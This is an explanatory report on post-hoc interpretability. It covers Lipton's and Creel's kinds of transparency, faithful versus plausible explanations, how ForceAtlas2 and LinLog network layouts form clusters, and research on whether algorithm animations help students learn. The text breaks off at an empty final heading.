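# Post-hoc interpretability: understanding an algorithm from its outputs and visible dynamics

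## What is post-hoc interpretability, and how does it differ from transparency?

Post-hoc interpretability means getting useful information about an algorithm from its outputs and visible behaviour, without necessarily learning how it works. Transparency means understanding the mechanism itself. A chess player can know an opponent's habits well without knowing how the opponent's brain works, and much of what people know about computer programs is of this kind.

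The contrast comes from machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn rules from data instead of getting them from a programmer. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called their models interpretable without agreeing on what the word meant, and grouped their claims under two questions. Transparency concerns how a model works, while post-hoc interpretation concerns what else users can learn from it besides its predictions. Lipton argues that people ask these questions when a test score doesn't measure something they care about, such as whether a hiring decision is legal or how a model will behave when conditions change.

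### Why a network's parameters do not explain it

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function that works roughly as a threshold. It then sends the result to neurons in the next layer. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. Stein and Raidl (2026) give the standard account of how these parameters get their values in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. Researchers collect examples with known answers, such as photographs of animals labelled with the animals' names. They also choose a loss function, which measures how far a prediction is from the right answer. A common choice is the squared loss, (y − f(x))², where x is the input, f(x) the network's prediction and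 y the true value. During training, a learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on the examples. The researchers then test the network on examples they held back, and put it to use if it does well.

No one ever writes down the rule that a trained network uses to tell a dog from a wolf. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

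A neural network can be hard to understand even when nothing about it is hidden. Anyone who has the network can print every parameter, and every number that passes between neurons on a given input. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, grant that such a printout is in a sense a complete account of the decision, but add that nobody could understand it except for the most trivial problems. The philosopher Kathleen Creel argues in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that someone with enough time could follow an image through thousands of neurons and correctly predict how the network will classify it. That person would still not know why the classification succeeds, how much each neuron contributed, or why a different network sorts the same pictures differently.

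It is also hard to work out what each neuron means one at a time, because Barez and colleagues report that single neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that people see as unrelated.

### Three kinds of transparency

Lipton divides transparency according to what a person understands: the whole model, its parts, or the procedure that trained it.

Simulatability applies to the model as a whole. A model is simulatable if a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. This test is less strict than it sounds. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a branching series of questions, may have a vast number of branches, while any single case passes through only a few of them. A doctor could then easily follow the tree for one patient without being able to hold all of it in mind. Creel therefore objects that working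 through one path from input to output is too weak a test, since that path might be the simplest one in the program.

Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. For example, one node of a medical decision tree might stand for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. But the meaning of a part can depend on the other parts. In Lipton's example, a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, has a weight for the link between vaccination and flu risk. That weight may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity, so anyone who reads it on its own may well misinterpret it.

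Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, researchers can prove that training will reach a single solution, even on data that nobody has seen yet. Lipton wrote in 2016 that deep networks, which have many layers, had no such guarantee, and that researchers did not understand why the methods for training them worked. Ten years later, Stein and Raidl call this gap learning opacity. They attribute it to training's sensitivity to the starting weights and the training data, and to the feedback built into each round of adjustment. They suspect that some of the opacity is permanent, because a procedure without these features would no longer be the same kind of learning.

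Lipton argues that linear models and rule lists are not necessarily more transparent than neural networks. A linear model with an enormous number of inputs, or a very long rule list, may be harder to take in than a compact neural network. Linear models also tend to need heavily engineered inputs to match a network's accuracy, and those inputs no longer make sense to a reader. Lipton finds the claim that linear models are more transparent uncontroversial only on the third count, the training procedure.

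### Four kinds of post-hoc interpretation

Post-hoc methods leave the model as it is and extract something more from it. Lipton describes four common approaches.

The most familiar kind of post-hoc explanation is a verbal one. In one system that Lipton discusses, one model learned to choose actions in a game, and a second learned to turn the first model's internal state into a verbal account of its strategy. The second model was trained on explanations from human players, so it learned to produce what a player would say, which might not have described what the first model was doing.

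Visualisation is another post-hoc method. Researchers may flatten a network's internal representations into a two-dimensional map on which similar items lie close together. They may also work backwards from the network to a picture, by repeatedly altering an image to strengthen the response of chosen neurons. When a team at Google did this, dog faces appeared all over the image for some neurons, probably because the training set contained many animals.

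A local explanation covers one decision rather than the whole model. The usual example is a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that would most affect the answer if they changed. To make one, researchers compute the gradient ∂S/∂xᵢ for each pixel xᵢ, which is the rate at which the network's score S for the correct class changes as that pixel changes. Changing a single pixel can produce a very different map, so a map may not hold even for a nearly identical image. LIME, another local method, fits a small linear model to the large model's behaviour near one case and uses the linear model's few weights as the explanation.

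The last approach is explanation by example. A network that has labelled a tumour malignant can also show the earlier tumours whose internal representations are most similar to that of the new one. Doctors do much the same when they cite case studies to support a treatment.

Lipton observes that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency. People are interpretable only post hoc, through what they say about their decisions and the comparisons they draw, and the process that makes a decision may be separate from the one that explains it. This somewhat weakens the case for requiring a machine to be transparent before anyone relies on it. But it is also a weak argument for post-hoc explanation, because people can use such explanations to hide their real reasons. Lipton gives the example of college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender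 discrimination.

### The algorithm, the code and the run

Lipton acknowledges that the division between transparency and post-hoc interpretation is not absolute, and Creel's account shows why. Creel discusses complex computer systems in general, including climate models and neural networks, and distinguishes three things a person might know about such a system.

Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. It is broader than Lipton's algorithmic transparency because it covers both the procedure that trains a network and the procedure the network learns. Climate models can lose functional transparency through years of local fixes that make the program work but have no principled justification. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Creel cites the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project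 whose scientists computed the same model with two standard software packages. Although the algorithm was well understood, comparing the results revealed coding errors that the field had not known about. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the computers of balloon-borne telescopes, which studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal.

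Any of these can be present without the others, so Creel's scheme is useful for thinking about what an observer gains by watching a program work. A display of the program at work shows states it passed through in one run, on a particular machine with particular data. The display does not reveal the algorithm itself, and someone who already knows the algorithm may still learn from watching. This happens with force-directed layouts, which draw a network by making all its nodes repel one another while linked nodes attract.

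Creel's scheme also covers methods that Lipton classes as post-hoc. When the Google team applied its image technique to a network that recognised dumbbells, it produced images of dumbbells with arms attached. The researchers concluded that the training photographs had perhaps never shown a dumbbell without someone lifting it. Creel counts this as a gain in run transparency because it revealed a fact about the data that could not be seen from the network's correct answers. Creel also credits LIME with a little functional transparency because it identifies the features that mattered to one decision. But LIME relies on a small linear model that the original system never builds, and Creel acknowledges that it wraps an "ersatz explanation" around what really happens. This may not deserve to be called transparency, but it is at least information, and a doctor would benefit from learning that a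 diagnostic program has been treating toe injuries as a sign of short sight.

### How far the term "post-hoc" reaches

Researchers use the word in different ways. In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) proposes a common framework for explanation methods and finds that the field's vocabulary is still inconsistent.

In its broad usage, "post hoc" refers to when a method is applied. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning*, call a method post hoc if it takes a trained model and extracts what the model has learned. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, also include methods that examine the model's internals, such as sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into more readable features, and experiments that alter an internal component to see how the output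 changes. They contrast these methods with models designed to be interpretable from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction.

Other authors reserve "post-hoc" for evidence that does not fully explain the mechanism. The textbook-like *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) separates post-hoc explanation from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computation inside a network. It treats saliency maps, displays of attention and written rationales as useful clues but not mechanistic explanations. Zhong takes a middle position, in which reading off a circuit that the model really uses counts as interpreting the model, but an added test that intervenes on the model counts as post-hoc. The same piece of circuit research could therefore be post-hoc, not post-hoc, or partly so, depending on whose definition is used.

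This report uses the term in its narrower sense, but extends it to cover a system's visible dynamics as well as its outputs. Visible dynamics are the intermediate states that a screen can show while an algorithm runs or trains, such as the moving nodes in a network layout, the falling loss curve of a neural network, or attention weights. In a transformer, the design behind today's large language models, an attention weight is the share of one position's attention that a layer gives to another position in the text. These are internal quantities, so a strict definition of a black box, as a system known only by its inputs and outputs, would exclude them. This report includes them because anyone can display and read them without an explanation of the mechanism, and many people have used them that way. It also uses "post-hoc" a little loosely, since an observer may be watching an algorithm that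 has not finished.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on distinguishing plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output.

Suppose a doctor glances at a rash, names the disease and, when asked, gives three reasons: the shape of the patches, the patient's age and a recent fever. The explanation is plausible, since all three reasons are in the textbook and a colleague accepts them. It is faithful only if they led the doctor to the diagnosis, and the doctor may not know whether they did. According to *Transforming clinical reasoning*, an article on the use of AI in diagnosis, experienced practitioners rely most often on pattern recognition that is largely automatic and unconscious.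 *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* (Schmidt and Mamede, 2020) describes a fast process of this kind that suggests a diagnosis and a slower, conscious one that checks it. It also mentions the theory that doctors store diseases partly as memories of earlier patients. So the doctor may have thought of the disease because the patient resembled someone from last week, and then used the three reasons to check the diagnosis. In that case, the reasons would describe the check fairly well but would poorly explain where the idea came from. Citing the resemblance to the earlier patient might be entirely faithful, but it would not convince a colleague.

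The colleague can still use the three reasons to test the diagnosis against the textbook. They are much less useful for predicting what this doctor will do with the next rash, or for finding out why the doctor keeps missing a certain disease, because both depend on how the doctor actually reaches a diagnosis.

Whether an explanation is faithful to a model is also separate from whether the model is right about the world. Murdoch and colleagues distinguish a model's errors about its subject from an interpretation's errors about the model. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This was correct in the data, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively, but it would have been dangerous as a guide to who needs treatment. "Low risk, because the patient has asthma" would be a faithful explanation of such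 a prediction. A doctor would find it absurd, which makes the explanation valuable because it prompts someone to look for the fault.

Lipton warns that developers who tune post-hoc explanations until users are satisfied may, deliberately or not, end up with an algorithm that produces misleading but plausible ones. Such tuning would remove oddities like the asthma rule first. Jacovi and Goldberg think the worst case may be a judge who receives both a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a convincing but unfaithful explanation for it. When little is at stake, such as when a service robot takes an odd route, Sheh and Monteath would accept an explanation that the user finds easy to believe, provided it fits what the robot does. For accident investigations and legal compliance, they want the true reason, and they warn that users may be unable to tell the two kinds of explanation apart.

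Jacovi and Goldberg take that last point further, arguing that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Showing that an explanation improves people's work does not establish its faithfulness either. They imagine a program that highlights parts of a text as the supposed grounds for its answer, choosing random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had no connection with how the program reached its answers.

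Perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable. An explanation that a person can absorb leaves things out, so for some input it will differ from what the model does, and a determined critic can usually find that input. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and to establish for which tasks and inputs a method is faithful enough to use. For example, a method might be faithful enough when the model's task is to judge whether film reviews are favourable, but not when it is to answer questions.

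## What does watching a network layout settle tell us?

Force-directed layouts are a good test of how much an observer can learn from visible behaviour, because the rules take up a few lines, the code is public, and anyone can watch the program run. Even so, it is surprisingly hard to say what the finished drawing means.

A network consists of nodes, such as people or websites, and links between them, such as friendships or hyperlinks. The data record which nodes are linked but not where to draw them, so a drawing program has to compute their positions. Gephi, a popular program for drawing networks, does this by default with an algorithm named ForceAtlas2. *ForceAtlas2, a Continuous Graph Layout Algorithm for Handy Network Visualization* (Jacomy, Venturini and colleagues, 2014) describes the algorithm as simulating a physical system in which nodes repel one another like charged particles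 and links pull their ends together like springs.

### How ForceAtlas2 places the nodes

ForceAtlas2 starts from an arbitrary arrangement and repeats a short calculation. For each pair of linked nodes, it computes an attraction equal to the distance d between them. For every pair of nodes, linked or not, it computes a repulsion of

k(deg₁ + 1)(deg₂ + 1)/d

where deg₁ and deg₂ are the nodes' degrees, meaning the number of links each one has, and k is a setting that controls the size of the drawing. The program adds up the forces on each node, moves the node a little way in the resulting direction, and starts again from the new positions. A further force, gravity, can pull all the nodes towards the centre so that unconnected parts do not drift away. No target picture enters into any of this. As *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* (2020) points out, ForceAtlas2 defines its forces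 directly, without first defining a loss function and working out the movements from it.

The smallest case is two linked nodes, with k set to 1 and gravity off. Each node has one link, so the repulsion is (1 + 1)(1 + 1)/d, or 4/d. At a distance of 6, the attraction is 6 and the repulsion about 0.67, so the nodes move together. At a distance of 1, the attraction is 1 and the repulsion 4, so they move apart. The forces balance at a distance of 2, where d = 4/d. Suppose each node moves by a tenth of the net force on it at every step. Starting from 6, the distance falls to about 4.9, then 4.1, then 3.5, and shrinks by smaller and smaller amounts as it approaches 2.

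If each node moved by the full net force instead of a tenth of it, the two would keep flying past each other. In large networks, nodes with many links are especially prone to this. ForceAtlas2 therefore measures how much the force on each node has changed since the previous step and slows down the nodes that keep changing direction.

Gephi also offers a "LinLog" mode, which replaces the attraction d with log(1 + d). The two nodes then balance where log(1 + d) = 4/d, at a distance of about 2.9. If a user switches the mode on after the nodes have settled at 2, the attraction drops to about 1.1 while the repulsion is still 2, so the nodes drift apart. In a large network, this mode makes clusters tighter relative to the whole drawing, but the user usually has to readjust the scale.

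With two nodes, a little algebra gives the final distance between them. With thousands, the force on each node depends on where all the others are, and the forces may balance in many arrangements.

### Why Gephi shows the nodes moving

To keep the motion on the screen smooth, Jacomy and colleagues gave up several techniques for speeding up a layout, such as arranging a simplified network first or running the simulation in phases. ForceAtlas2 also runs until the user stops it, so that people can change a setting and immediately see the effect.

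The paper also warns that hiding the process could lead people to believe that the placement was "unique or optimal". It is neither, because a different starting arrangement can give a different drawing, and the nodes can get stuck in a local minimum, where the forces balance even though a better arrangement exists. The drawing also has no axes, so a node at the top is not higher on any scale, and its position means something only in relation to the other nodes. Someone who drags a node across the screen and watches its neighbours follow can learn much of this without reading a formula.

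Watching a network layout settle provides what Creel calls run transparency and makes the algorithm's basic rule easy to grasp. But the user cannot tell from the rule alone what a particular cluster in the finished drawing represents.

### Groups that the eye cannot see

Mathieu Jacomy, who designed ForceAtlas2 and helped create Gephi, later examined what its drawings show. For one demonstration in *Situating Visual Network Analysis*, Jacomy (2021) generated networks with a known structure, called planted partitions. The nodes belong to two groups, and each pair of nodes is linked at random, with probability Pin if they belong to the same group and Pout if they do not. The two probabilities always add up to 100%, so at a Pin of 50% the groups make no difference and the network is random.

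ForceAtlas2 placed the nodes using only the links, so the colours Jacomy gave the two groups had no effect on the layout. When Pin was high, the drawing showed two separate clouds of nodes. At a Pin of 70%, the outline was close to a circle but still had a visible gap. At 60%, the gap had gone, leaving one round blob. The colours showed that the layout had still put each group on its own side of the blob, and this happened in network after network. Jacomy then printed twelve drawings without colours, six of networks with a Pin of 60% and six of purely random networks, and doubted that readers could tell which were which.

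Jacomy explains the result through Gestalt theory, the psychology of how people see separate things as groups. People look for gaps between the borders of two groups. The forces act on the distances between nodes, not on gaps, so the centers of two groups can be well apart while their borders touch. Jacomy compares the result to clay balls pressed into one lump.

Jacomy's demonstration relies on pictures and gives no error rate, because Jacomy did not count misplaced nodes or test how well viewers did. But a few clear cases are enough to show that a drawing without visible groups is poor evidence that a network has none. Visible groups can also mislead. Jacomy quotes the visualisation researcher Tamara Munzner, who warns that some nodes clump together only because other parts of the network repelled them.

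### Four rules for reading distance

People who publish network maps need a rule for reading them, ideally one short enough for a caption. Jacomy considered four such rules and rejected them all.

In a settled layout, linked nodes can be far apart and close nodes can be unlinked, even though the forces pull linked nodes together. Even in a map of Wikipedia articles about Europe, which has unusually clear clusters, about a fifth of the links were longer than average, and many nearby nodes had no link between them. Some networks cannot be drawn on a flat page with only linked nodes close together. In a star, for example, one central node is linked to many outer nodes, which have no links to one another. The page cannot hold all the outer nodes close to the centre and far from each other, and every extra node makes this worse.

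Another rule takes the distance on the page to represent the shortest path, the smallest number of links between two nodes. This deals with the star, where all the outer nodes are two steps apart. It fails when four or more nodes are all linked to each other, because every shortest path is then one step long. Venturini, Jacomy and Jensen (2019) point out in *What do we see when we look at networks* that no four separate points on a flat surface are all equally far apart. They also checked the rule on a network of nearly 6,000 Wikipedia pages about jazz musicians and bands. Distance on the page accounted for only about 17% of the variation in path length (R² = 0.167). The tenth of pairs closest on the page were typically two to four steps apart, and the farthest tenth three to five. Path length is too coarse a measure here because a few very well-connected nodes provide short cuts between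 almost any two others.

Commuting time is the average number of steps a walker following links at random needs to get from one node to another and back. Jacomy expected it to improve on path length, since it takes the surroundings of both nodes into account, but it had almost no relationship with distance on the jazz map (R² = 0.0025). A random walker can take many steps to reach even a neighbouring node, especially when well-connected nodes offer many links that lead elsewhere.

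Under the remaining rule, nodes are close if they are in the same cluster. Jacomy thinks this may well be true but finds it uninformative. The usual methods for finding clusters perform a calculation closely related to the layout's, so the rule explains the result of one calculation by the result of a similar one and leaves open what a cluster is.

The drawings are still somewhat informative despite the four failures. On the jazz map, nodes that were close on the page tended to be fewer steps apart, but the distances varied too much to infer much about any single pair. Venturini and colleagues therefore advise readers to ignore a node's exact position and look at where nodes are dense and where there are empty spaces.

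### What makes LinLog separate clusters?

The computer scientist Andreas Noack, who invented LinLog, had offered a mathematical account of why such layouts show clusters. Noack (2008), in *Modularity clustering is force-directed layout*, describes each layout by two numbers: a, the power of the distance in the attraction, and r, the power of the distance in the repulsion. For two nodes, or roughly for two groups that are each treated as one large node, the distance at which the forces balance is

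density^(−1/(a − r))

The density is the strength of the links between the two sides divided by the product of the two sides' weights. ForceAtlas2 has a = 1 and r = −1, and each node's weight is its degree plus one. The pair of nodes above therefore has a density of 1/4, and the formula again gives a distance of 2.

The formula shows why the choice of powers ought to matter. If the density of links between two groups falls to an eighth of what it was, the distance between them grows eightfold in Noack's LinLog, where a = 0 and r = −1. It grows by a factor of about 2.8 in ForceAtlas2, and only doubles in Fruchterman and Reingold's 1991 layout, where a = 2 and r = −1. LinLog should therefore separate weakly linked groups most clearly.

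Noack also connected layouts to modularity, a common score for dividing a network into clusters. Modularity takes the share of links that fall inside clusters and subtracts the share that would fall there by chance:

Q = Σ (links inside cluster c / all links − (total degree of c / total degree of the network)²)

Noack proved that if nodes may only be in the same place or exactly one unit apart, the best layout is the same as the division with the highest modularity. But this proof doesn't cover the drawings people look at. Gaisbauer, Pournaki and colleagues (2021) point out in *Grounding force-directed network layouts with latent space models* that it requires a repulsion that does not weaken with distance and a space with up to one dimension fewer than there are clusters. Gephi draws in two dimensions, with a repulsion that does weaken. Noack also expected the distance formula to hold only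 approximately for more than two groups.

Jacomy came to believe that the powers of the distance were not the main reason for LinLog's success. Noack's *Energy Models for Graph Clustering* (2007) had introduced two versions of LinLog. One repels all pairs of nodes equally at a given distance. The other uses what Noack called edge repulsion, which multiplies the repulsion by the degrees of the two nodes. Noack compared them on a network of trade between ten North American and European countries, which trade more within their own continent than across the Atlantic. The Fruchterman–Reingold layout showed no clear groups. LinLog grouped the countries mainly by total trade without edge repulsion, and by continent with it.

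Both LinLog drawings used the same powers of the distance, so the powers alone could not have produced the grouping in this example. ForceAtlas2 uses almost the same edge repulsion in all its modes. Its designers added this repulsion for a different reason, to reduce clutter by bringing nodes with few links closer to their well-connected neighbours. In 2014 they only speculated that it affected readability more than the powers did. By 2021, Jacomy regarded it as the main factor.

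Noack did give a mathematical reason for edge repulsion, which Jacomy rather passes over. Without it, nodes with many links gather in the centre and nodes with few links end up at the borders, whatever groups they belong to. Noack's analysis also implies that if all nodes have the same number of links, edge repulsion only changes the scale of the drawing. *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* (2020), which relates ForceAtlas2 to the mapping methods t-SNE and UMAP, found this in a network that linked similar images of handwritten digits. Most of its nodes had about the same number of links, and removing edge repulsion made the drawing about fifteen times smaller. The nodes in Jacomy's own two-group networks also have similar numbers of links, so something else must have sorted them. Jacomy's finding is therefore most convincing for networks with a few very well-connected nodes,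 the kind most Gephi users study.

Gephi's "LinLog" mode also differs slightly from Noack's model. Noack's attraction is equally strong at every distance, while Gephi's grows with the logarithm of the distance. If Gephi kept its repulsion but used a constant attraction of 1, the two nodes in the earlier example would settle 4 apart instead of 2.9. A user who interprets a Gephi drawing using Noack's proofs is therefore relying on proofs about a somewhat different algorithm.

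The usual measure of a layout's quality does not always match how easy it is to identify clusters in the drawing. In 2014, Jacomy and colleagues compared four layouts on 68 networks, using a quality score that Noack had proposed. The Fruchterman–Reingold layout scored best, but the researchers found clusters easier to identify in the drawings by ForceAtlas2 and its LinLog mode, and did not know how to measure that difference.

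### Why open code still needs study

Jacomy's *Unexplained because it works* (2024) argues from this history that "how an algorithm works does not explain what effects it produces". Designers publish a justification, users accept it, and the drawings are useful enough that nobody has much reason to ask whether the justification is right. In LinLog's case, the academic discussion was about the powers of the distance, while the feature that had the most effect on the layouts looked like an implementation detail. The algorithm became a black box in a social sense, even though anyone could read its code.

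Jacomy's thesis compares the problem to sand dunes, whose shapes nobody can read off the equations of thermodynamics. The comparison is a good one, although the layout's rules do determine the drawing, and anyone who runs the code with the same starting positions and settings will get the same result. But running the code, like tracing an image through a neural network by hand, gives a correct prediction without a shorter explanation of why these nodes ended up together. To find one, researchers have to experiment on the program, for example by giving it networks with known structure, switching off one feature at a time, and comparing the results.

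Jacomy therefore asks the field to value "post-hoc interpretability over principled justifications", particularly for opaque technologies, and to let designers publish an algorithm if they can show that it performs better, even if they don't know why. The evidence supports the call for post-hoc study better than it supports ranking such study above principled justification. Noack's mathematics led to a better layout, and it also predicts when edge repulsion will make no difference, which would be hard to establish by looking at drawings one by one.

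People also disagree about who decides whether an algorithm works. In slides for a talk on the same subject, Jacomy compares three methods for finding clusters in a network of airports. The Louvain method, a popular program that searches for a division with high modularity, made Europe one cluster and North America another. The Leiden method found one large cluster and a few small ones on each continent, and a statistical method by the network scientist Tiago Peixoto found many smaller ones. Louvain has a known bias towards clusters of similar size, which the newer methods correct. But some of the Gephi users Jacomy and a colleague studied wanted that bias, because a few large clusters are quicker to sort by hand. An anonymous reviewer complained that on this view users are always right even when they are wrong. Jacomy replied that people can have their own goals and their practices can still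 be criticized.

### Peixoto's objection

Peixoto (2024), in *Untangling the hairball using statistical inference*, argues that drawings are the wrong place to start. People readily see patterns that mean nothing, such as a face in a power socket, and Peixoto thinks network maps encourage this. A large network does not fit into two dimensions, so the layout distorts it, and viewers then find shapes in the distortion. Peixoto especially criticises researchers who judge other analyses by the drawing, for example by rejecting a set of clusters because its colours look mixed on the map.

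Peixoto's best example is a network of 200 white and 200 black nodes in which every link joins a white node to a black one. This is about as strong a pattern as a network can have, but a force-directed layout mixes the two groups, and someone who saw the drawing without colours would have no reason to suspect that there were two kinds of node. The mixing is unavoidable because links pull nodes together, and here they only join nodes of different colours. Such a layout can reveal groups whose members link mostly to each other, but Peixoto points out that networks can have many other kinds of structure.

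The same problem can affect real data. A well-known map of political blogs from the 2004 US election shows two camps that match the blogs' party allegiance. Peixoto's statistical method found many smaller groups within the camps. These groups looked jumbled on the standard map, so a researcher who trusted the map would probably have thrown out the result. Peixoto instead finds the groups first, then adds extra attraction between nodes in the same group. The new drawing shows that a fairly small subset of the blogs accounts for most of the citations between the camps.

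In a drawing made this way, visible separation is no longer evidence that the groups exist, because the program is designed to pull them apart. The evidence comes entirely from the statistical method. Peixoto intends this, and acknowledges that a different statistical model might find different groups. The approach suits a researcher who already has a question that a model can answer. Venturini and colleagues defend drawings for an earlier stage, when researchers are still working out what to ask and a blurred boundary on the map may reflect one that really is blurred.

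### Deriving the forces from a statistical model

Gaisbauer and colleagues tried to keep the force-directed layout but give its distances a definite meaning. They assume that each node has an unseen position in a social space, and that nodes are more likely to form a link the closer they are. The probability of a link from one node to another is

p = 1/(1 + exp(d² − α − β))

where α reflects how many links the first node tends to make and β how many the second tends to receive. If both are zero, the probability is 50% for nodes in the same place, about 27% at a distance of 1 and about 2% at a distance of 2.

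The program then looks for the positions that make the observed network most probable. It derives the forces from how a small move would change that probability. Each actual link pulls its two nodes together with a force of 2d, and each possible link pushes them apart with a force of 2dp. Once the layout settles, the model's expected number of links for each node equals the number it has. A reader can turn a distance on the map into a probability, which isn't possible with a ForceAtlas2 drawing.

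To test the method, the researchers generated networks with two groups of 100 nodes and varied the probability of links between the groups. The distance the layout found nearly matched the one the model implied. This shows that the program recovers the right positions when the model is true, but it can't show that real friendships or hyperlinks follow the model. This layout also assumes that closeness makes a link more likely, so it would probably fail on Peixoto's black-and-white network too.

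On a map of which German members of parliament followed each other on Twitter, ForceAtlas2 and the new layout arranged the parties similarly, so the broad arrangement does not depend on one particular choice of forces. ForceAtlas2 spread out the members within each party more. On a map of retweets about an open letter on free speech, it also showed a sharper division between the letter's supporters and critics than the new layout did. How polarised a debate looks may therefore depend partly on the forces chosen for the layout.

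Different starting positions still led to different results, and some runs on the parliamentary network placed the parties in a different order. The model at least provides a way to choose between arrangements, because it assigns each one a likelihood. The most likely arrangement was also more politically plausible than an alternative that put the Social Democrats closer to the market-liberal FDP than the Christian Democrats were.

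### Showing where clusters are uncertain

Instead of choosing one result, researchers can also display how much the results vary. Louvain makes some of its choices at random, so it can divide the same network differently each time, and most programs show only one of these divisions. Jacomy, Elli and colleagues, in *Cluster Ambiguity in Networks as Substantive Knowledge* (2025), run it 50 times. For each link, they calculate c, the share of runs that put its two ends in the same cluster, and then an ambiguity score:

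4c(1 − c)

The score is 0 if the two nodes are always in the same cluster or always in different ones, and 1 if they share a cluster in exactly half the runs. Two nodes that share a cluster in 45 of the 50 runs get 0.36. A node's score is the average of its links' scores. On the map, links within stable clusters are coloured, links that consistently run between clusters are black, and ambiguous links and nodes are white.

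The method was tried on a map of a small worm's nerve cells, which form no well-defined clusters. White covered much of the middle, while some areas at the sides were stable. A user can then see which nerve cells should not be assigned to a single cluster. The method is a proof of concept and has not yet been tested systematically with users.

Stability across runs does not prove that a cluster is real. In a test of the same method on a plain square grid, which has no groups by design, Louvain consistently found a cluster in each corner. In Jacomy's thesis, a similar procedure on a random network of 500 nodes produced clusters that covered different nodes from run to run, so repetition would expose those false clusters but not the ones in the grid.

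When Louvain was first run repeatedly for this work, its results were more alike than they should have been, because programmers had added shortcuts to make it faster. Some versions settled ties in a fixed way, and several, including Gephi's, chose a random starting node but then went through the rest in the order of the data file. These shortcuts do no harm to someone who wants one good division of a network. But they hid how much the algorithm's results really varied, and had to be removed before that variation could be measured.

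## Does seeing an algorithm run help people understand it?

Jacomy and colleagues kept ForceAtlas2's nodes moving on screen because they expected people to learn from watching the movement. Computer science teachers hoped the same of their algorithm animations, and researchers have tested many times whether students learn from them.

### Algorithm animation in the classroom

An algorithm animation shows the states a program passes through, for example bars changing places as a sorting routine puts them in order. Teachers have had animations like this since at least 1981, when the video *Sorting out Sorting* came out. Shaffer, Cooper and colleagues collected more than 500 of them for *Algorithm Visualization* (2010). They report that almost all teachers approve of animations and that students consistently like them, but that experiments on learning have had conflicting results.

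Hundhausen, Douglas and Stasko reviewed 24 of these experiments in a 2002 meta-study. More than 40% found no significant result, according to *Education and Evaluation*, a set of Saarland University lecture slides. Hundhausen and colleagues concluded that what students did with an animation mattered more than what it showed them.

A 1994 experiment by Lawrence and colleagues fits this conclusion. Students who created their own visualisations scored higher on a test than students who only watched one or saw none. Those who only watched did slightly worse than those who only listened to the lecture. Hundhausen and Douglas later found that students learned as much from making crude visualisations out of art supplies as from making polished ones on a computer. In experiments comparing individual features of animations, Saraiya and colleagues found that letting students control the pace helped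 most. Adding pseudocode, a plain-language outline of the program, made students spend longer on the material without understanding it better.

But activity does not always help. Jarc and colleagues built a system that periodically asked students questions while they watched. Its users spent significantly more time on the material than other students and did worse overall, although they did better on some questions.

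### Why prediction may matter more than movement

Tversky, Morrison and Betrancourt (2002) argued in *Animation* that even many of the successes were not due to animation itself. Their review covers lessons on complex systems, from computer programs to the human heart, and finds that researchers had often compared an animation with a still picture that showed less information. In one study, only the animated heart showed the paths of the blood. In another, students learned Pythagoras's theorem best from a continuous animation, but only that version showed every intermediate movement. More detailed still pictures might have helped the other students just as much.

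Some researchers also gave the animation group an extra task. Hegarty and colleagues asked students to predict how a machine would behave, then check their predictions against an animation. These students learned more than those who neither made predictions nor saw the animation. Prediction is known to help by itself, so the result does not show that the movement helped. Later studies by the same researchers, on how a toilet cistern flushes, found no benefit from animation alone.

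Byrne, Catrambone and Stasko (1999) tested whether animation and prediction help students learn computer algorithms. According to Tversky and colleagues, watching an animation helped college students about as much as looking at still pictures and predicting what the algorithm would do next. Prediction may help because students can see from the next picture that they were wrong, whereas students who only watch can find each step reasonable without noticing that they would have expected a different one.

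Tversky and colleagues also explain why movement might hinder understanding. Their Congruence Principle requires a picture to match the structure of the idea it conveys, which favours animation for anything that changes over time. Their Apprehension Principle requires that people can perceive and understand the picture accurately, which is often not true of animations. Painters drew the legs of galloping horses wrongly for centuries because the movement was too fast to see. When Lowe showed beginners animated weather maps, they noticed whatever stood out and missed the causes of the weather. A row of still pictures lets people go back and compare two moments, which is hard to do while an animation is playing.

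By this reasoning, a large network layout is hard to learn from because thousands of nodes may move at once. Gephi users can at least stop the layout, change a setting and run it again. Tversky and colleagues think this kind of control could overcome many of animation's drawbacks, though they noted in 2002 that nobody had yet done the proper experiments.

Even an animation that helps at first may not help for long. Palmiter and colleagues used either animated demonstrations or text to teach people to use a computer help system. The animation group finished the training faster but was slower in the test. A week later, the text group had improved and the animation group had got worse.

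### What students learn from watching

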